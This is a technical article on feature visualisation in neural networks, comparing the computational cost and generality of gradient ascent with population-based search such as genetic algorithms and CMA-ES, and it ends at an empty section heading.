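# Computational cost and generality in neural network feature visualisation: gradient ascent compared with population-based search

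## What feature visualisation is, and two ways to search for an image

Feature visualisation is a family of techniques for finding out what the individual parts of an artificial neural network respond to. A network that sorts photographs into categories contains many thousands of small computing elements. A training procedure, rather than a human designer, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix how strongly one element influences the next) until the network sorts the photographs correctly. Anyone who inspects the finished weights sees only long tables of numbers. To visualise what one element responds to, a researcher uses a search procedure to build an image that makes it respond very strongly. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) did this for the "ladybug" output of four image classifiers and got red-and-black spotted patterns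 from all four.

The idea of feature visualisation comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call an image that makes a cell fire strongly the cell's preferred stimulus. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, presents feature visualisation as the same experiment applied to artificial networks.

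The obvious way to find a preferred stimulus is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that produce the strongest responses. The survey lists several weaknesses in this method. The collection may not contain the most informative images. Also, if an element responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch matters. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that a synthesised image helps because it separates the causes of a response from things that only correlate with them. It acknowledges that photographs have the big advantage of variety, since a collection includes images that produce everything from weak to strong responses, while a search tends to return one extreme example.

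### The unit, its activation and the image sought

A *unit* is the part of the network the researcher chooses to study. It may be a single neuron, which takes its input from one patch of the image, or a channel, which is all the neurons in a layer that apply the same filter at different positions. It may also be an output, such as the score for "goldfish". *SALVE* (2025) extends feature visualisation to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a list of numbers, only a few of which are active at once.

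The *activation* of a unit is the number it returns for a given image. If x stands for the image and f(x) for the activation, the image sought is

x* = argmax f(x)

where "argmax" means "the x for which the following quantity is largest". The search for this image is *activation maximisation*. The network's weights stay fixed throughout and only the image changes, which reverses the arrangement in training, where the images stay fixed and the weights change.

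As it stands, the formula may have no solution. A first-layer unit computes little more than a weighted sum of pixel values, so making the image more intense can raise the sum without limit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, therefore searched only among images of a fixed overall magnitude. Under that limit, the best image for a first-layer unit is exactly a scaled copy of the unit's own weights. Deeper units have no such shortcut. Their activation can have many separate peaks across the space of possible images, and a search that climbs one of them cannot confirm that it is the highest. The result is the best image that a particular search found, so two searches can return different pictures for the same unit, and a poor picture may reflect the search more than the unit.

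The image also depends on which number we use as the activation. Classifiers usually use a function called softmax to convert their raw output scores into probabilities that sum to one. A search that maximises the probability of "goldfish" can succeed by lowering the scores of every other category while barely changing the goldfish score. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising the raw scores, which Zhu and Cangelosi also use.

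### One small image, forward and back

MNIST, a standard practice dataset of handwritten digits, uses greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. The network receives an image in this format as a list of 784 brightness values, one per pixel. The target might be a unit in the third layer.

In a *forward pass*, the computer calculates the target unit's activation from the image. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies each of the 784 brightness values by its own weight for that value, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The second layer takes these results as its inputs and passes its own results to the third layer, where the target unit produces its activation, for example 2.0.

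A *backward pass* goes through the same calculation in the opposite direction. Starting from the activation, it uses the chain rule of calculus to work out, layer by layer, how much a small change in each input would change the activation. This procedure, usually called backpropagation, produces 784 numbers, one for each pixel, which together form the *gradient*. If a pixel's entry is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.005, from 2.0 to 2.005. A negative entry means that darkening the pixel would raise the activation. The gradient is accurate only near the current image, so the computer has to calculate it again after any sizeable change to the picture.

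An experimenter could get nearly the same list without a backward pass by brightening one pixel at a time and recording the change in activation. That would take 784 extra forward passes for this image. It would take 154,587 for the 227 × 227 colour images that go into CaffeNet, a classifier used in much of this literature.

### Two searches

Gradient ascent uses the backward pass. It starts from an image, usually random noise, and runs the network forward and backward to compute the gradient. It then changes all 784 pixels at once in the direction of the gradient, which raises the activation if the step is small enough, and repeats the cycle with the new image. Zhu and Cangelosi run 1,000 steps for each picture. Only the step size and stopping point are left to trial and error. The search climbs towards a local maximum that depends on the starting image.

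Population-based search uses only forward passes. It starts with a set of candidate images, perhaps 20 or 40, and obtains one activation for each as its score. The score rates the whole image and doesn't show which pixels contributed to it. A *genetic algorithm*, a common form of this search, is more likely to choose high-scoring candidates as parents. In each round, called a generation, it builds new candidates by combining the numbers of two parents, adds random changes and scores the new set. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), another form, draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and moves that distribution towards the candidates that scored best.

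One forward and backward pass on the small image gives the target's activation and shows how to change each of the 784 pixels to increase it. In population-based search, one *evaluation* shows the target one image and returns only a score. Population-based search is therefore likely to need many more images. Only experiments can show how many more, because the number depends on the target and on how many numbers the search has to set.

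### White-box and black-box access

A backward pass requires the network's weights and the intermediate results of the forward pass. An experimenter who has these has *white-box access*. With *black-box access*, the experimenter can only present an input and read the response. The standard example of a black box in this field is a brain. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, point out that gradients are available for artificial networks because all the connections and weights are known, and that current technology cannot provide anything comparable for a living visual cortex. They also mention a second case, a vision model whose architecture and weights the experimenter cannot obtain.

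The terms "white box" and "black box" describe the experimenter's access as much as the target. A unit in CaffeNet is a white box to anyone who has downloaded the network, but Xiao and Kreiman deliberately treated such units as black boxes so that they could easily and repeatedly rehearse an experiment meant for neurons. Population-based search is slower than gradient ascent but more general, because it works with either kind of access, whereas gradient ascent on the target itself requires a white box.

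Security researchers face much the same problem when they try to fool a classifier that they can only query, and Xiao and Kreiman took two of the optimisation algorithms they tested from that research. Another way to deal with the missing gradients is to use those of a stand-in model. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes models, built on artificial networks, that predict the responses of the human visual cortex in a brain scanner, and applies activation maximisation to the models. The images are only as good as the models' predictions of those responses.

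### Image generators and image codes

Neither search has to work on pixels. An *image generator* is a trained network that turns a short list of numbers, the *image code*, into a picture. The generator that recurs most often in this literature takes a code of 4,096 numbers. In the version that Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used, it produces a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, which is 196,608 numbers, so the search has 48 times fewer values to set. If G is the generator and h the code, the problem becomes

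h* = argmax f(G(h))

and the picture is G(h*). A change to one number in the code alters many pixels together, in ways that the generator learned from real photographs. A change to one pixel usually adds a speck.

Gradient ascent in the code space runs a backward pass through the target and then through the generator. A population-based search runs both networks forward only, so the target can remain a black box. With either method, the generator runs on the experimenter's own computer.

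The choice of search and the choice of image space are therefore separate decisions. An experiment that compares gradient ascent on pixels with a genetic algorithm on codes changes both, so a difference in results cannot be attributed to either one alone. Olah and colleagues warn that when the generator is a strong learned model of images, it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the unit and which come from the generator.

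### Where the two searches came from

Erhan and colleagues gave activation maximisation its name in a technical report of June 2009. They worked with small networks of three hidden layers, trained on 28 × 28 digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran the search from nine images of random pixel values. Most of the nine led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer unit's activation need not have one dominant maximum, and they acknowledged that they might have been "consistently lucky". They also noted that the technique applies to any network whose gradients can be computed, a condition that has divided the field since. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied gradient ascent to convolutional networks trained to classify photographs, and obtained pictures with some recognisable parts,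 such as dog faces and fox ears.

Evolutionary search for preferred stimuli is about as old as gradient ascent. Ponce and colleagues credit Connor's group (2008, 2011) with first using genetic algorithms to choose each new stimulus based on the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The best-known early example for artificial networks is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which evolved images and scored them only by the network's confidence that they belonged to a given class. On the 28 × 28 digit task, with every pixel mutating independently, each run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked like static, although the researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures.

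In the same paper, gradient ascent on a photograph classifier also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images, so the problem was not specific to evolution. Both searches did what the formula specifies, which does not include making the image recognisable to a person. The paper nevertheless proposed one of its evolutionary methods as a new tool for visualising features, on the grounds that separate runs produced different patterns for the same class and so revealed several of the features the network had learned.

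Researchers working with gradients introduced generators in 2016 to get more natural pictures. XDream, published in 2019, kept the generator but replaced the gradients with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm proposes codes, the generator turns them into images, and the target returns one score per image, which the algorithm uses to choose the next set of codes. Ponce and colleagues used XDream on neurons in macaque monkeys, and Xiao and Kreiman tested it extensively on units in artificial networks. The approach is still in use. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used CMA-ES to search the codes of two different generators, guided by the responses of monkey neurons. On network units, where both methods were possible, they ran gradient ascent as well as evolutionary search.

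Most people who visualise a network can choose either method, but the published figures are not directly comparable. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 gradient steps, while Xiao and Kreiman (2020) describe a standard XDream run as using 10,000 images. A gradient step includes a backward pass and an evaluation does not, the two procedures search different spaces, and neither figure is the minimum that the method needs. Evaluating 10,000 images on a network takes computing time. In the monkey experiments, which reached the same total with 40 images a generation for up to 250 generations, a run took one to three hours and lasted only as long as the animal was willing to look at the screen. Someone who has the network's weights needs to know whether population-based search ever finds an image good enough to justify the extra evaluations, while someone without them needs to know whether a usable image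 will appear before the budget runs out.

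## Counting the cost of a visualisation

The simplest measure of a search's cost is the number of evaluations, where each image shown to the target counts as one. This measure suits experiments on a brain, where showing the images takes most of the time. In *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, Wang and Ponce (2022) put the usual limit for such an experiment at 1,000 to 3,000 images, which take 20 to 40 minutes. Evaluations are a poorer measure for a target that runs on a computer, because an image counts as one evaluation whether the network is small or very deep, and the count leaves out backward passes.

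### Forward passes, seconds and settings

Gradient ascent and population-based search can be compared in forward-pass equivalents, where one equivalent is the compute needed to run the target network once on one image. An evaluation takes one equivalent. A step of gradient ascent takes one for the forward pass and usually one or two more for the backward pass, so 100 gradient steps take about as much compute as 200 to 300 evaluations of the same network.

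This unit leaves out computation outside the target. A search over image codes runs the generator for every image. If the generator uses as much computation as the target, an evaluation takes two forward-pass equivalents, and a gradient step through both networks takes at least four. Gradient ascent on pixels avoids this extra computation because it has no generator. In a brain experiment, the generator adds almost no time, because a computer produces an image much faster than an animal can view it.

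The optimiser also does its own arithmetic. Gradient ascent needs only a multiplication and an addition for each number it changes. CMA-ES keeps a table of how every number in the code varies with every other, which has almost 16.8 million entries for a 4,096-number code. The original version decomposes this table after each update, and the work grows with the cube of the code's length. DiagonalCMA, a simplified version, keeps only the 4,096 entries on the table's diagonal, so the work grows in proportion to the length. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that a count of function calls doesn't include the arithmetic around them. That arithmetic can be ignored only when each call takes far more computation, which isn't the case for full CMA-ES on a small network.

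Wall-clock time covers the whole computation, but it also depends on the processor, the software and the batch size. A graphics processor can run 40 images through a network much faster together than one at a time, because it processes them in parallel. Batching doesn't reduce the number of evaluations, since the target still scores all 40 images. In two benchmarks that Wang and Ponce ran with 3,000 evaluations per search, DiagonalCMA took 23.0 seconds without batches and 6.6 seconds with batches of 40. Full CMA-ES went only from 104.5 to 97.0 seconds, because the optimiser's own arithmetic took up most of the time.

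Population-based search gains most from batching, since the candidates in one generation don't depend on each other. Batching isn't possible when the search is run on a brain, which has to view images one at a time. In gradient ascent, each step needs the result of the one before it, although a researcher can run searches for many units in parallel.

These counts leave out the runs a researcher makes to choose settings such as the step size. In their first benchmark, Wang and Ponce left 12 optimisers at their default settings. In the second, they tuned two settings of a further CMA-ES variant and gave the genetic algorithm settings from earlier work. The 3,000 evaluations allowed for each run don't include that tuning. A researcher who tries ten step sizes and shows the best picture has used ten runs. If the chosen step size then works for a thousand other units, the tuning adds very little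 computation per unit.

### Why a gradient costs so little

Computing 784 partial derivatives takes less than 784 times as much computation as one activation. Gasnikov and colleagues show why with a function that multiplies its inputs together. With 1,000 inputs, the product takes 999 multiplications. The partial derivative for one input is the product of the other 999, so computing every derivative separately would take 998,000 multiplications.

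Backpropagation instead works backwards through the 999 multiplications already done. The derivative of u × v is v with respect to u, and u with respect to v, and the computer already has both values. It therefore needs only two new multiplications at each stage, or 1,998 in all. The product and its whole gradient together take 2,997 multiplications, three times as many as the product alone.

The same reasoning applies to any function made of simple operations. The backward pass visits each operation once and does a small, fixed amount of work there, so the amount of computation relative to the forward pass doesn't grow with the number of inputs. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a version of this result in 1983. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the general observation to Phil Wolfe and cites Andreas Griewank for its current name, the *cheap gradient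 principle*.

Published values for the multiple differ, partly because they measure different things. Baur and Strassen's value of 3 covers only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a limit of 5 on the multiple when cost is the size of the circuit of additions and multiplications that computes a polynomial. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) says the multiple is below 6 and typically 2 to 3, whereas *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says 4 to 5 is common.

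We can count the multiplications in a neural network directly. A layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons has 78,400 weights, and the forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication. The backward pass takes 100 derivatives, one for each neuron, and multiplies them by the same 78,400 weights to get derivatives for the 784 inputs. Feature visualisation needs only these two passes, because the weights stay fixed. Training also needs a derivative for every weight, which takes another 78,400 multiplications. A gradient for the image alone therefore takes about two forward-pass equivalents, including the forward pass, and a gradient that also covers the weights takes about three. Many software libraries compute derivatives for both the image and the weights unless the user switches off those for the weights.

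Backpropagation also needs more memory than a forward pass alone. A forward pass can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. In the worst case, the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. Checkpointing reduces it by keeping only some of the results and recalculating the rest, which adds computation. *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018) describes an alternative to the full gradient, the slope in one chosen direction, which takes no more memory to compute than the function value. The storage is seldom a problem for one image and an ordinary classifier, but a target that barely fits in memory may leave no room for it.

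### The same gradient from scores alone

The pixel-by-pixel substitute for a backward pass goes by the name of *finite differences*. If e_i stands for a change in the i-th input alone and θ for the size of the change, the estimate of each partial derivative is

(f(x + θe_i) − f(x)) / θ

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time therefore takes 150,529 forward passes, including one for the unchanged image. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as two forward passes, roughly 75,000 times less.

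An image code of 4,096 numbers reduces the count to 4,097 evaluations per gradient, which is still more than the 3,000 that Wang and Ponce allowed. A gradient search with that limit would end before its first step. The 10,000 images of a standard XDream run would be enough for two gradients.

The estimate is also inexact, because the formula does not account for the function's curvature when θ is large, and rounding errors grow when θ is very small. A neuron's response also varies even when the same image is shown twice, which can easily hide the effect of changing one number in the code. Population-based search avoids this computation because it never measures the whole gradient.

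### How the price grows with the number of dimensions

Theorists have worked out how many more steps a search needs without gradients, mostly for convex functions, which have a single valley and no separate local minima. They write about minimising a function, which covers our case because maximising an activation is the same as minimising its negative. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, a preprint that led to a joint paper with Vladimir Spokoiny, analysed a method that tests one random direction at a time. It draws a direction u from a Gaussian distribution and computes

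g = ((f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ) · u

where μ is a small number. This takes two evaluations, however many dimensions there are. On average, g equals the gradient of a slightly blurred copy of f, but any single g is mostly random. For very small μ, its average squared length can be up to n + 4 times that of the true gradient, where n is the number of dimensions. The method has to take steps about n times shorter to keep this randomness under control, and so it needs about n times as many.

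Nesterov and Spokoiny bound the number of steps needed to minimise a function f of n variables. They assume that f is convex, that its gradient changes no faster than a constant L allows, that the search starts within a distance R of the minimum, and that every evaluation is exact. Ordinary gradient descent then takes on the order of LR²/ε steps to get within ε of the minimum, while the random method takes at most on the order of nLR²/ε on average. Faster versions reduce these to the order of √(LR²/ε) and n√(LR²/ε), so the factor n remains. In Nesterov's own test, gradient descent reached the highest accuracy he tried in 7,654 steps, and the random method took about 31,055n. He thought his cautious step size probably explained the extra factor of four.

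A network unit's activation can have many separate peaks, so it doesn't satisfy the convexity assumption. Nesterov also gives a bound for smooth functions that aren't convex, which again grows in proportion to n, but it guarantees only a point where the gradient is close to zero, and that point may be a poor local peak. His bounds apply to his own method, not to genetic algorithms or CMA-ES.

Lower bounds for methods that use only function values also apply to population-based search. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied convex problems with random noise. To reach an error of ε in d dimensions, a method that can test two points under the same draw of the noise needs on the order of d/ε² rounds, compared with 1/ε² for a method that uses gradients. If it gets only one value per draw, it needs on the order of d²/ε² rounds. Recording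 from a neuron is closer to this last case, because the noise differs each time an image appears.

A unit in an artificial network normally returns the same activation each time, and Gasnikov and colleagues warn that the bounds for noisy problems don't carry over to exact values. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, settled much of the exact case. They proved that for smooth convex functions any method needs at least the order of

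d · min{d, √(LR²/ε)}

evaluations to succeed on every such function with a probability of at least two-thirds. At moderate accuracy this matches the faster version of Nesterov's method, so no cleverer algorithm can remove the factor of d for the whole class. The proven constants are small. With 4,096 dimensions, the theorem rules out success with fewer than 1,280 evaluations, or at most 4,096 when the required accuracy is very high, which is far too loose to predict the length of a real run.

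Batching could let a laboratory with enough processors finish quickly, but it wouldn't remove the need to run every evaluation. For convex functions with a limited slope, Gasnikov and colleagues describe a method in which the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, n, while the number of successive rounds grows only with the fourth root of n. For 4,096 dimensions, that root is 8.

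### Why practice can beat the worst case

The factor n applies when all dimensions have equal curvature. A random step moves in all n directions at once, so its length is limited by the sum of their curvatures, while a gradient step is limited only by the largest curvature. If all 4,096 directions curve equally, the sum is 4,096 times the largest curvature. If only 50 directions curve equally and the rest hardly curve, the sum is about 50 times the largest, and the search needs roughly 50 times as many steps as gradient ascent. The number of directions with significant curvature is the *effective dimension*.

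MeZO adjusts language models with around a billion weights using only forward passes. It works even though the worst-case bound implies a slowdown by a factor of about a billion. Gasnikov and colleagues suggest effective dimension as an explanation, but stress that this is a hypothesis and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Image codes may also have a low effective dimension, since many changes to a code hardly alter the image. Wang and Ponce found that CMA-ES searches moved mainly along the leading directions of the image space, although 3,000 evaluations were too few to explore all 4,096 dimensions. Their finding is consistent with a low effective dimension but doesn't measure it, and they tested only one generator.

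The location of the best point matters too. Dorn and colleagues show that if the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates has a known limit, the factor that depends on dimension falls from d to √d, or from 4,096 to 64. Only a search that uses the right geometry gets this reduction.

### What a fair cost report states

Anyone who claims that one search is cheaper than another should give these details for both:

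- the number of images the target received, including those from restarts and abandoned runs, and for a brain the number of times each image appeared
- the total in forward-pass equivalents, with the multiple assumed for a gradient step and whether the gradient covered the weights
- how many numbers the search had to set, and whether they were pixels or an image code
- the generator's forward and backward passes, and its size relative to the target
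- the wall-clock time, with the processor and batch size, and the share that went on the optimiser's own arithmetic
- the peak memory, and any use of checkpointing
- which settings the researchers tuned, on which units and with how many runs, and which they left at their defaults
- the stopping rule, the activation reached and how much it varied between repeated runs

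## Running gradient ascent

Gradient ascent needs a trained network and software that computes derivatives automatically, which all the common machine-learning libraries do. A run goes as follows:

1. Choose the unit and the objective, which is the exact number to maximise. For a single neuron this is the activation at one position, and for a channel it is usually the average over all positions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Zhu and Cangelosi pick one entry in that list and combine its values across all the tokens.
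2. Choose a starting image, usually random noise. A search that starts from a photograph may hardly change it. Nguyen and colleagues mention a picture that still looks like a school bus but that a network labels "ostrich".
3. Run the network forward and backward to get the gradient, ∂f/∂x. The layers after the unit play no part, so a unit in an early layer costs less to visualise than an output.
4. Change the image by x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
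5. Regularise, which means pushing the image towards something more natural, and clip any pixel that has left the permitted range.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the activation reaches a chosen threshold or the steps run out.

The step size takes trial and error partly because gradients are much larger in some layers than in others. The tutorial *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* divides each gradient by the standard deviation of its entries, so that a step size of 0.1 changes the pixels by a similar amount for any unit. Other implementations use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each value being optimised according to its recent gradients.

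### Four steps on a toy unit

Take an image of three pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and a network with two neurons, a and b, that feed the target unit f:

a = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃)

b = max(0, 2x₁ − x₃)

f = a + b

The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Many image classifiers use it.

Suppose the search starts at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The sum for a is 0.3 and the sum for b is −0.1, so b returns zero and f is 0.3. Only a contributes to the gradient, which is (1, 2, −1). With η = 0.1, the new image is (0.3, 0.5, 0.4). A linear estimate from the gradient gives an activation of 0.9, but the true value is 1.1 because the step also made b active.

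The gradient is now (3, 2, −2) because both neurons contribute. The next step gives (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) and an activation of 2.8, and the one after gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.0) and 4.5. A fourth step would reach (1.2, 1.1, −0.2), which is outside the permitted range, and without clipping the activation would keep rising indefinitely. Clipping changes this to (1, 1, 0), where f is 5, the highest value any permitted image can produce.

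### Why the plain method produces noise

On a real network, the same steps usually raise the activation but produce a picture that nobody can recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture made this way for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, and the network classifies the picture as a bell pepper. Such pictures are full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness jumps between neighbouring pixels instead of changing gradually across an object.

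Gradient ascent can produce checkerboard patterns, partly because networks shrink images as they process them. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves along a row two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under two filter positions, and pixels 2, 4 and 6 under only one. If all the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at the pixels covered twice. Repeated steps turn this difference into stripes, or a checkerboard in two dimensions. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues call this an important part of the explanation but say that they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

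The number of pixels also matters, because changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation can increase it a lot, even when no single pixel has much influence. This is also a common explanation of adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples, so the two problems seem to be related.

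### Ways to get a recognisable picture, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty R from the objective, which changes the update to

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* combines it with a penalty on large pixel values. Neither penalty needs another pass through the network, so the extra computation is tiny, but someone has to choose λ. Total variation also blurs real edges, which the unit may respond to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects more generally that hand-designed penalties may bring in biases from outside the network.

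**Random transformations.** Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount. A pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel stops activating the unit after a shift of one pixel, but an eye or a wheel still activates it. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels. Resampling an image takes little time compared with running a large network, but the search may need more steps because each step follows the gradient for only one random transformation. Averaging over several transformations at each step gives a steadier direction, but each transformation needs its own forward and backward pass.

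**Fourier parametrisation.** Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Olah and colleagues optimise the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, and scale the waves so that the fine ones change more slowly. If a fine wave has a scaling factor of 0.1 and a broad one has a factor of 1, the same gradient in plain gradient ascent moves the fine wave only a hundredth as far, because the factor is applied once when the program computes the gradient and again when it turns the result back into an image. They transform the colours in a similar way, based on how colours vary together in the training photographs.

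Describing the image as a sum of waves changes which peak the search is likely to climb and how fast, but it doesn't rule out any image or move any of the peaks. Olah and colleagues found that pictures looked better and developed sooner, though they couldn't tell whether ordinary gradient ascent would have reached the same result if run for longer. Each step also has to convert the waves to pixels and run a backward pass through that conversion, which takes very little computation compared with running a large classifier.

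**A generator prior.** Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced gradient ascent on image codes in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). The update becomes

h ← h + η ∂f(G(h))/∂h

They also clipped the code and weakly penalised large values in it. Of the remedies here, this one adds the most computation, because of the passes through the generator. It also requires training the generator on a large set of photographs, although the same generator can then be used for many targets. The images look more natural, but they show little variety.

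**Fixed Fourier magnitudes.** Fel and colleagues developed MACO to produce natural-looking images without a generator. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of photographs and searches only over the phases. This halves the number of values to search. It also keeps fine waves from becoming stronger than they are in an average photograph, and prevents the search from raising the activation just by increasing the overall contrast.

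MACO needs no λ and uses only two random transformations, a crop and some added noise. Computing the average magnitudes takes one pass through a photograph collection, and a researcher can reuse them for every network. MACO also maps which parts of the picture mattered most by averaging the pixel gradients already computed during the search. Its main weakness, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't show images with an unusual balance of fine and broad waves, and some units may respond to such images.

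All these remedies tend to lower the activation. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, removing the crops and noise from MACO raised the average output score from 5.05 to 11.7, and removing the transformations from the older Fourier method raised it from 3.22 to 12.4. In both cases the images moved further from real photographs on the two measures Fel and colleagues used. A higher reported activation may therefore come from a weaker regulariser rather than a better search.

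### Step counts and run times

Published step counts differ by a factor of more than 200. The longest runs in the table below come from *Feature Visualization*. Shu (2026) also used a long run of gradient steps in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, on the closely related problem of finding an image that reproduces a layer's activity. The last column assumes that each step takes as much compute as two to three forward passes, and leaves out any savings from stopping at an early layer.

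| Implementation | Target network | Gradient steps | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* | VGG19 | 10 | 20–30 |
| Fel and colleagues | FlexiViT, ViT and ResNetV2 | 256 | 512–768 |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | Four networks, including ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Shu, comparison search | ResNet18 | 2,000 | 4,000–6,000 |
| *Feature Visualization* | GoogLeNet | 2,560 | 5,120–7,680 |

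The tutorial's script takes about a minute on a laptop without a graphics processor, and one optional line of code makes it about twice as fast. The script starts from a 300 × 300 image of noise, and after ten steps its picture of one channel in the middle of VGG19 shows what the tutorial's author considers "clearly the same feature" as the version in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images. Shu's 2,000 steps took 24.4 seconds per image, or about 12 milliseconds per step. The two times are hard to compare because the networks and machines were different and the tutorial's time covers the whole script.

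Researchers choose a step count that gives good pictures and then use it for every unit, including units that need far fewer steps.

### Vision transformers and other recent networks

Most of the early work used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Fel and colleagues argue that the 2017 Fourier method fails on newer networks, however many transformations it uses. They made ten pictures for each of the 1,000 outputs of a vision transformer, and these had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They saw no such excess in pictures from older networks such as VGG.

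Six other classifiers were also tested on the pictures. For images made from a vision transformer, they chose the intended category for 48% to 84% of MACO's images and 25% to 62% of the older method's. MACO did better with all six, but the older method still did far better than random guessing among 1,000 categories, which would be right 0.1% of the time, so "fails" is too strong a word for it.

Zhu and Cangelosi's 2025 results also suggest that a Fourier search with random transformations can work on a transformer. They got recognisable colours and textures from ViT-B/16, although the images were more abstract and diffuse than those from convolutional networks. They report that the search gets harder as models grow, especially with large vision transformers, and suggest that the gradients become less informative. Their comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of design, because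 the only transformer they tested was also the largest of their four networks, with 86 million weights against 25.6 million for the next largest.

Gradients can still guide a search through much deeper models. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) ran gradient ascent through a 40-layer vision transformer and a model fitted to predict brain-scan responses from it. Using the same settings for every visual area, they produced images whose features became larger and more complex from one area to the next, as neuroscientists would expect. Images for an area that responds to faces had face-like features and raised its predicted response to about four times that for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent take this high response as a sign that the search finds adversarial "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples.

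Other recent papers apply established methods. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the method of Olah and colleagues to visualise concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activity that represent ideas such as "boat". Without the method's random transformations, the search often produced high-frequency noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise several neurons together by maximising the sum of their activations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses real images instead of synthesising them. It shows the patches that activate each feature most, rather than whole photographs, because an early-layer feature may respond to only one patch.

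### Inversion without a search

Shu's own method avoids iterative search, but it has a different purpose, which is to show what visual structure a chosen layer or channel has extracted from a particular photograph. The usual way to do this is the 2,000-step search listed in the table, which tries to find any image that produces the same activity as the photograph.

The new method makes a single backward pass and corrects the result at several points along the way. The corrections are needed because backpropagation returns the sensitivity to each value, not an estimate of the value. Shu therefore runs 4,096 photographs through the network beforehand and fits matrices that convert the sensitivities at each point into estimates of the activity there. A second set of matrices corrects the remaining errors. Both sets work for new photographs and different channels without refitting.

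On ResNet18, an inversion took 0.139 seconds instead of 24.4, about 176 times faster, not counting the time to fit the matrices. The matrices take up from 0.83 GiB of storage for ResNet18 to 15.5 GiB for ConvNeXt-B, and a researcher has to refit them whenever the network's weights change. The method needs full white-box access because it uses derivatives throughout.

This method doesn't replace activation maximisation, because it needs a source photograph and doesn't search for the image that a unit responds to most. In one test on ResNet18, Shu combined the layer activity from one photograph with the derivatives from another. The result closely matched the photograph that supplied the derivatives, with a similarity of 0.939 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and barely resembled the one that supplied the activity, at 0.034. Shu regards this dependence on the source as part of the method's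 purpose, but it limits what the result can show about what a unit responds to in general, because much of the picture comes from the chosen photograph.

### How gradient ascent fails

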